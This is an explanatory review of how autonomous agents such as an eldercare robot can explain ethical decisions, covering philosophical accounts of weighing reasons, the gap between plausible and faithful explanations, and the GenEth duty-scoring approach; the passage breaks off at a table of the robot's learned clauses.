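# Feature-based explanations of ethical decisions by autonomous agents, and how far they can be relied on

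## What it means for an agent to explain an ethical decision

An autonomous agent is a computer system, with or without a robot body, that chooses its own actions based on what it senses. Common examples are delivery drones, self-driving cars and household robots. Some of their choices affect people in ethically important ways, and those people may want to know why the agent acted as it did. A feature-based explanation names properties of the case, such as harm, a promise or what somebody wanted, and states how each counted for or against the action. Researchers can generate such explanations in several ways, but it is harder to find out whether the named features determined the decision, because anyone can list plausible reasons for almost any action.

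*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an elder-care robot that illustrates most of the concepts involved. The robot has reminded its only patient to take her medicine, and she has refused. It has six possible actions, which include returning to its waiting position, notifying a human overseer at once, and warning her that it will notify the overseer if she keeps refusing. It warns her. If the patient's visiting daughter asked why, the robot might answer that missing the dose could harm her mother, and that a warning puts less pressure on her than reporting her straight away.

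The harm and the pressure are ethically relevant features, meaning properties of an action, an outcome or a situation that can bear on whether it is good or bad. Such a feature gives a normative reason when it counts for or against a particular action, and a normative reason has a weight as well as a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason to keep quiet, and what the speaker ought to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other. The agent's verdict is its conclusion, in the robot's case that warning is better than the five alternatives. The decision procedure is whatever computation led to that verdict.

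The care robot's software turns sensor readings into yes-or-no facts (reminded, refused, battery full), scores every action on how far it would satisfy or violate a set of duties, and ranks the actions using a principle that a learning program extracted from ethicists' judgments. Although ethically relevant features are present at every stage, Liao and colleagues report that the existing version could not explain any of its actions, because the links between facts, duties and ranking were implicit in a decision tree and a learned formula. They had to add a layer of formal argument to produce explanations.

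Some philosophers use "autonomous" in a stricter sense. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) holds that a machine's behaviour counts as action only if it can reasonably be explained by reasons the machine gives, as well as by its mechanism. Hooker imagines a household robot that has skipped the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that a mechanic advised it to avoid water until they have a rustproof coating. If the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, Hooker thinks it is rational to regard it as an agent. That may be a fair test of agency, but it is a poor starting point for studying explanations, because the robot could talk sensibly about rust even if rust had nothing to do with why it skipped the dishes, and a study of explanations needs to find out whether that has happened.

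*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) distinguishes two ways for designers to make an agent behave well. They can remove the bad options, or they can leave the options open and rely on the agent to weigh them, as with a car that may break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. The distinction affects what an explanation can contain. If a care robot has no command for locking a patient in her room, respect for her freedom cannot be the reason it did not lock her in.

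### Judging actions and judging states of the world

A verdict can be about an action ("Do not press an adult who has refused") or about a state of the world, however it came about ("It is worse if she goes to bed without her medicine"). *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) connects these two kinds of verdict with schools of ethics: deontologists specify what an agent should or should not do, while consequentialists put values on outcomes and favour the actions that produce better ones.

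An agent can judge actions partly by predicting the states each would lead to, comparing the values of those states, and counting the result for or against each action. A feature of a state, such as an untreated illness, can then become a reason for an action, such as giving a warning that makes the illness less likely to go untreated. This reason can be mistaken if either the value or the prediction is wrong. For example, a missed dose may be as bad as the robot's designers thought, but the warning may still do nothing to make the patient take it. Other features, such as a broken promise or a disregarded refusal, belong to the action itself and may count against it even if everything turns out well.

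Most real explanations mix the two. Langley's main example is a driver who runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver later explains that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic law. He breaks rules about actions to bring about a state, his friend's survival, while taking care not to hit anyone.

### Three questions inside one "why"

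The daughter's question could mean at least three things. She may be asking which features of the warning make it good or bad, whether those features together justify it, or whether the robot acted because of them.

The reasons that justify a decision can differ from the reasons the agent acted on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she is corrupt and introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity may justify the tax, but it would be false to report it as her reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. That accurately reports his motive but doesn't justify the killing, since she was faithful and infidelity would be no reason for murder anyway.

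In philosophy, a motivating reason is a consideration that moved an agent to act. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to machines in a functional sense, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output, without implying awareness. They want explanations to report motivating reasons because systems make mistakes. If the patient never heard the reminder and the robot's software recorded her silence as a refusal, an accurate answer to her daughter would cite the recorded refusal, and the daughter could then correct the record. An answer that gave only good reasons for warning people who refuse medicine would hide the error.

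A justification gives reasons why an action was right, whether or not the agent acted on them. An explanation, in the sense that matters for checking a machine, lists the features behind the verdict and how each affected it. It is faithful if it correctly reports what in the decision procedure produced the verdict. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Langley, for example, calls an agent "justified" if it follows society's norms and explains itself in terms of them, which combines justification and explanation.

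### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the program reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers in natural language processing had often confused the two, and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other kind of explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

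People can make better decisions with an explanation even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human raters from tests of faithfulness, because a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

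*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be both plausible and objectively correct even though the model reached the same conclusion by another route. This mismatch is especially hard to notice in ethics because most people already have firm views about which features should matter. When a patient refuses medicine, for example, an explanation that cites harm and autonomy will sound right to them whatever the machine computed.

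Langley rejects plausible rationalisation after the event and concludes that agents should make their decisions in transparent ways from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of such designs. They point out that attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, were considered inherently interpretable until later tests cast doubt on this. They also expect that no explanation of a complex model will ever be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, so that an explanation can be judged faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem. Researchers cannot observe a language model's decision-making directly, so they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and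 may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### How the agents are built

The content of a faithful explanation depends on how the agent makes decisions. In agents with explicit rules, people can read the ethical part. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a design called GRACE, whose moral module contains a set of reasons, default rules that lead from reasons to actions, and a priority order for resolving conflicts. A separate module pursues the agent's goals within what the moral module permits. When the agent misbehaves, a human adviser supplies the action it should have taken and the reason for it. An explanation can cite the moral rules that applied, but these rules do not explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another, because the other module makes that choice.

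In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Designers define a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, which maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. A care robot that lost many points for a missed dose and a few for pressuring the patient might well learn to warn. The reward reflects what the designers cared about, but the trained policy usually runs without it and may respond to something that only coincided with reward during training, such as the time of day. Citing the reward as the robot's reason is therefore a guess about what training produced.

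Language models learn to predict text and then to follow instructions. Many recent ones write out their reasoning before they answer. Since a model computes each word from the words before it, that reasoning can influence the answer, but the answer need not depend on it. Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced it, though they may still describe what did. Of the three kinds of agent, language models most easily produce plausible explanations, and they will do so for nearly any verdict.

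### Why a person who acts on advice needs the reasons

Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, mentions several purposes for these explanations: finding where a machine's moral capacities are defective, working out who is responsible, and letting humans keep control of a situation. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adds a reason for human control that needs no moral premise, namely that a person may notice evidence that the system is mistaken or is working outside its domain. A less comfortable reason to want explanations is their influence on users. Liao and colleagues cite findings that justifications change users' attitudes toward a system more than other types of explanation do, though these findings concern how plausible the justifications seem.

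Baum and colleagues give the most developed of these arguments, which concerns responsibility. When a fully automated system wrongs someone, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The developers may have built the best system anyone could and still not have foreseen this particular output. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that in many high-stakes cases a human should make the final decision, using the system's recommendation. But that person is responsible only if she meets an epistemic condition, which requires her to be in a position to know what she is doing under the description that matters. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not directly for the harm.

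In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is considering April, a Black woman who has applied for a management post. The hiring system recommends against her because of a hidden bias. The system is accredited, Herbert has good grounds for trusting it, and he follows its advice. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. He might be responsible if he could see the system's reasons. Even if the system had relied on her college, hobbies and zip code, the odd combination could make him examine the recommendation more closely.

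Unexplained advice is harder to use when the system and the user disagree. Suppose Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three because of her grades, experience and knowledge of a foreign language, which are good but inconclusive reasons. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her particular strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. Even if he and the system usually agree, advice that helps only when it matches what he would have done anyway has little value.

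If Herbert had the system's reasons, he could find where he disagrees with it. They may differ over a fact, such as how much relevant experience April has, or over how a fact should bear on the decision. In one variant, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for Yale and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has low morals in this variant, agrees that the bribe cancels the credit but considers a rich, well-connected family an asset. Telling him that the system would have recommended April without the bribe does not separate these two roles, and he accepts only one of them. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for the role and weight of each reason.

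They concede that Herbert can go by track record if one party's is clearly better, though in hiring it is difficult to establish who has been right. They also accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable where there is no time for a handover, as in some driving emergencies, or where little is at stake. A further objection is that Herbert knows, in the disagreement, that he cannot tell who is right. He could ask for a second opinion or decline to decide, and if he goes ahead anyway, his ignorance may not excuse him. The argument seems to show more convincingly that he cannot decide well than that he is not to blame.

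Experiments offer only indirect evidence about how explanations affect responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with one, two, four or all six actions available. People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash, and felt that they knew less and did less to cause it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. These results fit the view that responsibility requires both understanding and causal influence. But the study varied the available actions, not the explanations, and it measured how responsible people felt rather than whether they were responsible.

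Herbert is also an unusually good overseer because he ranked the applicants before he saw the system's list. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research in which requiring people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, though people preferred designs without this requirement. If an overseer hasn't formed a view, seeing a reason on the screen may just make the recommendation easier to accept.

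The reasons Herbert reads may not be the ones behind the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues say that an explanation should cite information that contributed to the recommendation and contain no confabulations. For neural networks, whose workings people cannot easily read, they allow an approximation in which a simpler model is built to give much the same recommendations for similar applicants, and the reasons are taken from that model. This works only if systems that agree in their outputs also agree in their reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as an assumption behind much of the field, without endorsing it. The simple model could reject April and everyone like her because such people soon leave, while the network rejects them because of their zip code. Herbert would then weigh a reason that played no part in the recommendation, and might turn April down believing the decision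 was justified.

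## How features become reasons, and why verdicts do not reveal them

A hiring system that rejects April because of her zip code and one that rejects her because similar people soon leave would give Herbert the same recommendation. Two agents may likewise agree that an action is wrong while relying on different features, or on the same features in different ways. To explain this, we need a more exact account of how features become reasons and how reasons produce a verdict.

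### Weighing reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a common model that compares options in pairs by the weight of the reasons for each. An option is permitted if no alternative has weightier reasons for it, forbidden if at least one alternative does, and required if it is the only permitted option.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child safely, but you will miss your friend. If the child's life has a weight of 100 and the promise has a weight of 25, saving the child is required and going to the café is forbidden. The promise still counts, so a full explanation would list it as an outweighed reason. The numbers are illustrative, and philosophers disagree about whether reasons have weights this precise.

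An agent with several reasons for the same option also needs a way to combine them, and simple addition sometimes fails. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may count for less, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. The fact that a gunshot would cause pain is a reason not to fire, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding the two counts the same pain twice. One remedy is to add only fundamental reasons that don't overlap, such as how miserable the run would be. Any method that gives each feature a number can run into this problem, including the attribution methods that researchers apply after a decision.

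The model also has trouble if saving the child would leave you with severe burns. Most people would say that you may save the child but don't have to. With one weight per reason, both options are permitted only if their reasons tie exactly, and the tie would break if the child were holding a small dog that you could save too. Some philosophers therefore give each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is its power to make an option permitted, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives forbidden. Avoiding severe burns has a lot of justifying weight but little or no requiring weight, so it makes staying outside permitted without making going in forbidden.

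The philosopher Tucker has developed a theory of this type, and *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a formal procedure. An option is permitted if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. The paper illustrates this with a puzzle with three options: stand by, save a child and suffer burns, or keep a promise and go to a café.

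| Option | Compared with | Its justifying weight | The alternative's requiring weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | Save the child | 500 | 100 | Survives |
| Stand by | Go to the café | 0 | 25 | Loses |
| Save the child | Stand by | 100 | 0 | Survives |
| Save the child | Go to the café | 100 | 25 | Survives |
| Go to the café | Stand by | 25 | 0 | Survives |
| Go to the café | Save the child | 525 | 100 | Survives |

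Standing by is the only forbidden option, and it is forbidden because of the promise. You avoid the burns whether you stand by or go to the café, so the burns give you no reason to prefer standing by to going to the café. The child's life matters much more than the promise, but citing it would not correctly explain why you may not stand by. A good explanation also has to specify the alternative, since avoiding burns counts for 500 when the alternative is saving the child and for nothing when it is going to the café.

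Yu and colleagues also add a way to choose among permitted options. In their example, a judge must give custody of a child to one parent. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The mother's better school district has weights of 6 and 2. Both choices are permitted, because each parent's justifying weight is at least the other's requiring weight (7 against 2, and 6 against 3). The judge then compares the margins, which are 5 for the father and 3 for the mother, and chooses the father. Yu and colleagues made up these weights for illustration, and the decision depends on them: if the school district had a justifying weight of 9, the mother would win by 6 to 5. The rule for combining weights is also a choice, and *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (van der Torre, 2024) defines several classes of such rules. An agent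 that cites weights to explain a decision should therefore also explain where they came from, whether its designers set them or it learned them from cases.

### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent moral theories without requiring numerical weights. In their framework, a context is a situation in which an agent has to choose among certain options, and its description can include any circumstances that might matter, even who the agent is. A theory specifies the set of permissible options, R(K), in each context K. They call the theory's verdicts across all contexts its deontic content.

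Ranking the options from best to worst doesn't always explain the verdicts. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If there are big, medium and small slices, the medium and small ones are both permissible. If the big slice has gone, the medium slice is now the biggest, and only the small one is permissible. No fixed ranking of slices gives both verdicts, because the first requires the medium and small slices to tie and the second requires the small slice to rank higher. Even where a ranking exists, it reveals little about reasons, since anyone told that one option is better than another can still ask what makes it better.

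Dietrich and List therefore describe options by three kinds of properties. An option property, such as a meal being vegetarian, belongs to the option whatever the context. A context property, such as the menu having at least two dishes, belongs to the situation. A relational property, such as being the most calorific dish on the menu, depends on both.

A theory then has two parts. The first specifies which properties matter in each context, written N(K). If two contexts have the same context properties, the same things must matter in both. The second part is a ranking of bundles of properties, which specifies how they matter. To reach a verdict, take each available option x and keep only those of its properties that matter in the context. Call this bundle N(x, K). An option is permissible if its bundle outranks or ties with the bundle of every available option:

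R(K) = { x available in K : N(x, K) ≥ N(y, K) for every y available in K }

Here "≥" means "outranks or ties with". For the dinner guest, the only property that matters is the relational one of not being the biggest slice on offer, and having it ranks above lacking it. The medium slice has this property when the big slice is on offer and loses it when the big slice is removed, so both verdicts follow.

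In this framework, a theory is consequentialist if only option properties ever matter, provided that the description of each option includes all the consequences of choosing it. Dietrich and List illustrate the contrast with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, and offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills one. A consequentialist who wants to minimise deaths treats only the number of deaths as relevant and ranks one death above ten, so Jim must accept. A non-consequentialist might add a second relevant property, that the person choosing kills someone, and rank every bundle that contains it below every bundle that doesn't. Jim must then refuse, although ten people will die.

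This second property is relational. When the captain kills ten people, this counts as killing by the chooser if the captain is choosing, but not if Jim is. The non-consequentialist theory therefore permits Jim to let the captain kill ten people but forbids the captain to kill them.

Relational properties can also account for verdicts that seem cyclical. Suppose an agent would save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment rather than cure one person of a terminal illness, and would save several billion people from a very slight impairment rather than help the 10,000. But it would cure the one dying person rather than help the billions. Dietrich and List reproduce all three verdicts with one consistent ranking, which orders options by total welfare but puts any disrespectful option below all the others. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the alternative is saving the dying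 person. An explanation of the third verdict therefore has to mention disrespect, which made no difference to the other two.

### Different reasons, same verdicts

The two theories about Jim give different verdicts, so a single question is enough to tell them apart. Other theories agree on every verdict but disagree about the reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism recommend essentially the same actions. Dietrich and List don't rely on Parfit's example, but they show more generally that one set of verdicts often fits more than one combination of relevant properties and ranking. They compare this to the problem in science that two theories can predict the same observations.

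Sometimes rival explanations fit equally well only because nobody has tried a case where their predictions differ. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) applies the same framework to the choices people actually make. In its example, Pauline likes large fruit but politely avoids taking the last fruit of any kind. William does the same unless he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners. If a basket contains two small apples and a big banana, each of them takes an apple. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, Pauline still takes an apple but William takes the banana.

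An observer who had seen William choose only from baskets without chocolate would have no evidence of this difference, and might predict that he would stay polite. Dietrich and List prove that predictions about new contexts are accurate if the explanation that fitted the old choices still applies and no new circumstance starts to affect what the agent cares about. William's choices violate this condition, but the observer could not tell this from his earlier behaviour.

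Two care robots could differ in the same way. Suppose both stop urging a patient to take her medicine once she has refused. One stops because it gives weight to her refusal, the other because urging rarely works after a refusal. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see how they treat a patient who has refused but would give in under pressure.

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, describes a similar difficulty. Suppose you choose coffee in a red cup over peppermint tea in a blue cup because of the taste. An explanation based only on cup colour would predict your choice equally well. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake, but Schwarz's more basic objection is that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property matter to an agent. They could define such properties as the agent's reasons, but then the framework would presuppose reasons and could not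 explain what they are. The objection seems right. Researchers can use the framework to state rival explanations precisely, but they need other evidence to choose between them.

In other examples, no further choice could help. Dietrich and List consider a theory on which parents should promote every child's welfare but count their own child's welfare twice. Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. Suppose one option gives Alfie a welfare of 5 and Bertie 2, and another gives Alfie 3 and Bertie 5. On this theory, Alf should choose the first option, because its total for him is 12 (2 × 5 + 2) and the second's is 11 (2 × 3 + 5). Bert should choose the second, because his totals are 9 (5 + 2 × 2) for the first and 13 (3 + 2 × 5) for the second.

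At least three explanations fit. In the first, the relevant properties are Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare, and the ranking changes with the person choosing. In the second, the ranking stays fixed, but the identity of the person choosing is itself a relevant property. In the third, the relevant properties are the welfare of "the agent's own child" and of "the other child", with neither child identified by name. All three give the same sums for any pair of options, so no choice Alf or Bert could face would show which is correct.

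William's choices have the same ambiguity. Perhaps chocolate stops him from caring about politeness, or perhaps he always cares about it but ranks size above politeness whenever there is chocolate in the basket. Both explanations predict the same choice from every basket, so his choices cannot show which is right. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if a theory on which different things matter in different contexts explains a set of verdicts, then so does some theory on which the same things always matter. The second theory may have to count facts about the context among the things that matter.

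Verdicts do rule out some explanations. For example, the properties of the options alone cannot explain the dinner guest's choices among slices or the ban on Jim killing someone. But such conclusions depend on an agreed list of properties that could matter. Without one, we could fit any verdict perfectly by using properties such as "being this option in this context" and ranking the permissible options first, but we would learn nothing about why those options are permissible.

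Some philosophers, including Jamie Dreier, think little is at stake when two theories agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who takes reasons seriously should care what makes an action right as well as whether it is right. With a machine, the disagreement can be partly factual. One program might store the two children's names and look up a different set of weights for each father, while another might work out which child is the agent's own and double that child's welfare. Both would make the same choices for Alf and Bert, but an accurate explanation of one program would misdescribe the other. If a third parent, Carla, arrived with her own child, the second program could handle her immediately, while the first would need a new entry. Choosing between two explanations matters much less if they describe the same computation in different words.

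A tester therefore cannot always tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. If two explanations would give different verdicts in some new case, the tester can try to construct that case. Otherwise, the tester needs evidence about the decision procedure itself.

### When the same feature counts differently

According to atomism, a feature that is a reason in one context is a reason with the same direction and weight in every other. Holists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, disagree. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, lists several of his examples. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you had stolen it from the library. A promise normally gives me a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if I made it under duress. The pleasure an action would give someone usually counts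 in its favour, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against it.

Dietrich and List turn the distinction into a formal test. In an atomistic theory, adding the same property to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. This holds if every property has a fixed number and the agent adds the numbers up. The stolen book case fails the test. Returning a borrowed book ranks above keeping it, but once we add to both options that the lender stole the book, returning it no longer ranks higher.

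If holism is true, an explanation that names only the feature omits the conditions that affect whether it is a reason and how much it weighs. Holists distinguish these conditions from the reason itself. A disabler, such as the theft or the duress, stops a feature from being a reason, and an enabler makes a feature a reason when it otherwise wouldn't be. Other facts change only how much a reason weighs. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason to help them if nobody else is around, and perhaps a weaker one if they caused the problem themselves. Many holists explain parents' special concern for their own children this way. On their view, the fact that Alfie is Alf's son gives Alfie's welfare extra weight for Alf.

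An agent that refused to return a book because the lender had stolen it should therefore say that it had borrowed the book and that the theft cancelled the usual reason to return it. If it said only that it was not required to return the book, the agent's owner could not tell whether it had failed to notice the loan, considered the loan irrelevant, or thought something else outweighed it. If the agent was wrong, each of these mistakes would need a different correction.

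Some philosophers recognise another role, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises to consider only their daughter's interests when spending a bonus. The pleasure they would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but they have promised not to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether exclusionary reasons exist. An agent designed to use them would have to report which considerations it had set aside, because a list of weights would not show this.

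Some facts also count as reasons only because something else matters. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but Schwarz points out that you ultimately care about staying dry and warm. The rain matters because it makes the umbrella a means to that end. He argues that Dietrich and List model only ultimate reasons, while everyday explanations often cite facts like the rain. A care robot that said "the dose is four hours overdue" would be citing a fact of this kind, and its listener would also need to know that a late dose could harm the patient.

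Atomists reply that Dancy has described only part of each reason. The full reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from you and you rightfully own it, and the full reason to keep a promise is that I made it freely. These fuller features, they say, always count in the same direction. Dancy objects that we might have to keep adding conditions that must be present and disablers that must be absent until the description includes nearly everything about the situation. Principles that long would be useless for deciding what to do. But according to *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples. Dancy also argues that even if the list always stops somewhere, nothing about the nature of reasons guarantees that it must. This argument would show at most that reasons need not be constant, not that they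 all vary.

*Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book *Ethics Without Principles*, raises a related objection. It argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate, and that some ultimate reasons do seem constant, since it is hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity (2002) defends an intermediate position, that some considerations count for an action in some cases and against in others, while other considerations always count the same way.

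Verdicts may not settle this dispute either. Dietrich and List show that anyone free to redefine the properties can always find an atomistic theory that fits the verdicts, although the properties may be very artificial. "A book you rightfully own" is a natural property, but one that combined every relevant fact about a case would explain very little. As long as an explanation mentions rightful ownership, it makes little difference to the recipient whether ownership is part of the reason or a condition on it.

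Testing an agent by changing one feature at a time can mislead the tester about which features affect its verdicts. Suppose the tester starts with a case in which the agent borrowed a stolen book from the thief, and removes the fact that the agent borrowed it. The verdict stays the same, so the tester may conclude that the agent ignores borrowing altogether. The same change might have reversed the verdict if the lender had owned the book.

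## Agents that compare actions by duty scores

The elder-care robot ranks its actions using two small tables of numbers, so anyone can check its explanations line by line. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, call this kind of program a value-driven agent. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and real versions of the robot, and Liao and colleagues took the numbers for their example from that work.

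The design starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty overrides it. Defenders of this approach have offered no general rule for conflicts between duties, but they think the overriding duty is often obvious in a particular case. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, therefore have a computer infer the missing rule from cases on which ethicists agree. They expect enough agreement because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They would not let machines decide where ethicists disagree.

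### From perceptions to scores

The robot describes its situation with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has ignored a warning. In the refused-medicine example, four are true: it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, she has refused, and the battery is fully charged.

A decision tree, a branching series of questions about these perceptions, then scores each action on seven duties. The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, benefit her, minimise time without interaction, respect her autonomy, and prevent long periods of immobility. Scores run from −2 (the action greatly violates the duty) to 2 (it greatly satisfies the duty). A higher score is always better, so a 1 for "harm" means the action helps to prevent harm.

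| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Engage" means trying to get the patient's attention, and "seek task" means returning to the waiting position. Some of the scores make obvious sense. For example, notifying an overseer at once counts as a greater intrusion on the patient's autonomy than warning her. Other scores are puzzling. Charging counts as improving readiness even though the battery is already full, and returning to the waiting position counts as doing the patient some good.

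An action's scores change with the situation. In another table in the slides for *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding the patient scores 1 on commitments and every other action scores −1, and the robot reminds her. Once she has heard the reminder and refused, repeating it scores −1 on commitments.

### How GenEth learns to rank actions

The rule that ranks the actions comes from GenEth, a program Anderson and Anderson (2014) built to develop ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit every positive example and no negative one. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), two earlier systems used the same method: MedEthEx, which gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminded patients to take medication.

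Each training case compares two actions. An ethicist enters the relevant features, the degree to which each is present, and which action is better. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's to get a positive example, and reverses the subtraction to get a negative one. The principle it learns is a list of clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause:

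p(a₁, a₂) holds if there is a clause u such that, for every duty d, score of a₁ on d − score of a₂ on d ≥ u(d)

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the learning process with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not intervene. The two options score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone scores 2 higher on autonomy, so the positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative one is (0, 0, −2). GenEth begins with every minimum as low as possible, which makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the minimums until the negative example no longer meets them. In this case, requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough.

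In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over, which gives the positive example (0, 2, −2). Its reverse, (0, −2, 2), passes the existing clause, so GenEth adds to that clause a minimum of −1 for staying in lane. The positive example still fails the clause because of its autonomy score, so GenEth adds a second clause that requires only an advantage of at least 1 for staying in lane.

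Later cases can bring in new features, such as the speed limit. If two cases have identical scores but ethicists give opposite answers, GenEth treats this as a contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a missing feature or a wider range of degrees. After six cases, the driving principle has five clauses. An action is preferable if it meets any of these conditions:

1. It is at least 1 better at staying in lane.
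2. It is at least 1 better at preventing collisions.
3. It is at least 1 better at preventing harm to people.
4. It is at least 1 better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 worse at preventing harm.
5. It is at most 1 worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

Because GenEth raises a minimum only to exclude a contrary example, its clauses can be much too general. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back. Taking control is better by clause 1, whatever happens to the pedestrian, and leaving the driver alone is better by clause 3, so the principle treats the two options as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover driving and that more would refine the principle. One more case would correct this mistake, but only if someone thinks to add it.

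Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which counts how often ethicists choose the same action as the program. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and there was no question on which most of them disagreed with it. But one of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%).

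Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, which the learned principles were built to reproduce, so on those the test could show only whether other ethicists shared the original judgments. The most contested topic was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, a problem similar to the care robot's. Anderson and Anderson think rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement. It probably would, but noticing which features matter is part of an ethicist's skill. The test also compared only verdicts, so an ethicist could agree with the program for different reasons.

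### Ranking the robot's six actions

The robot's principle has ten clauses, which Liao and colleagues label u1 to u10. Each clause gives the minimum differences in duty scores required for one action to rank above another.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
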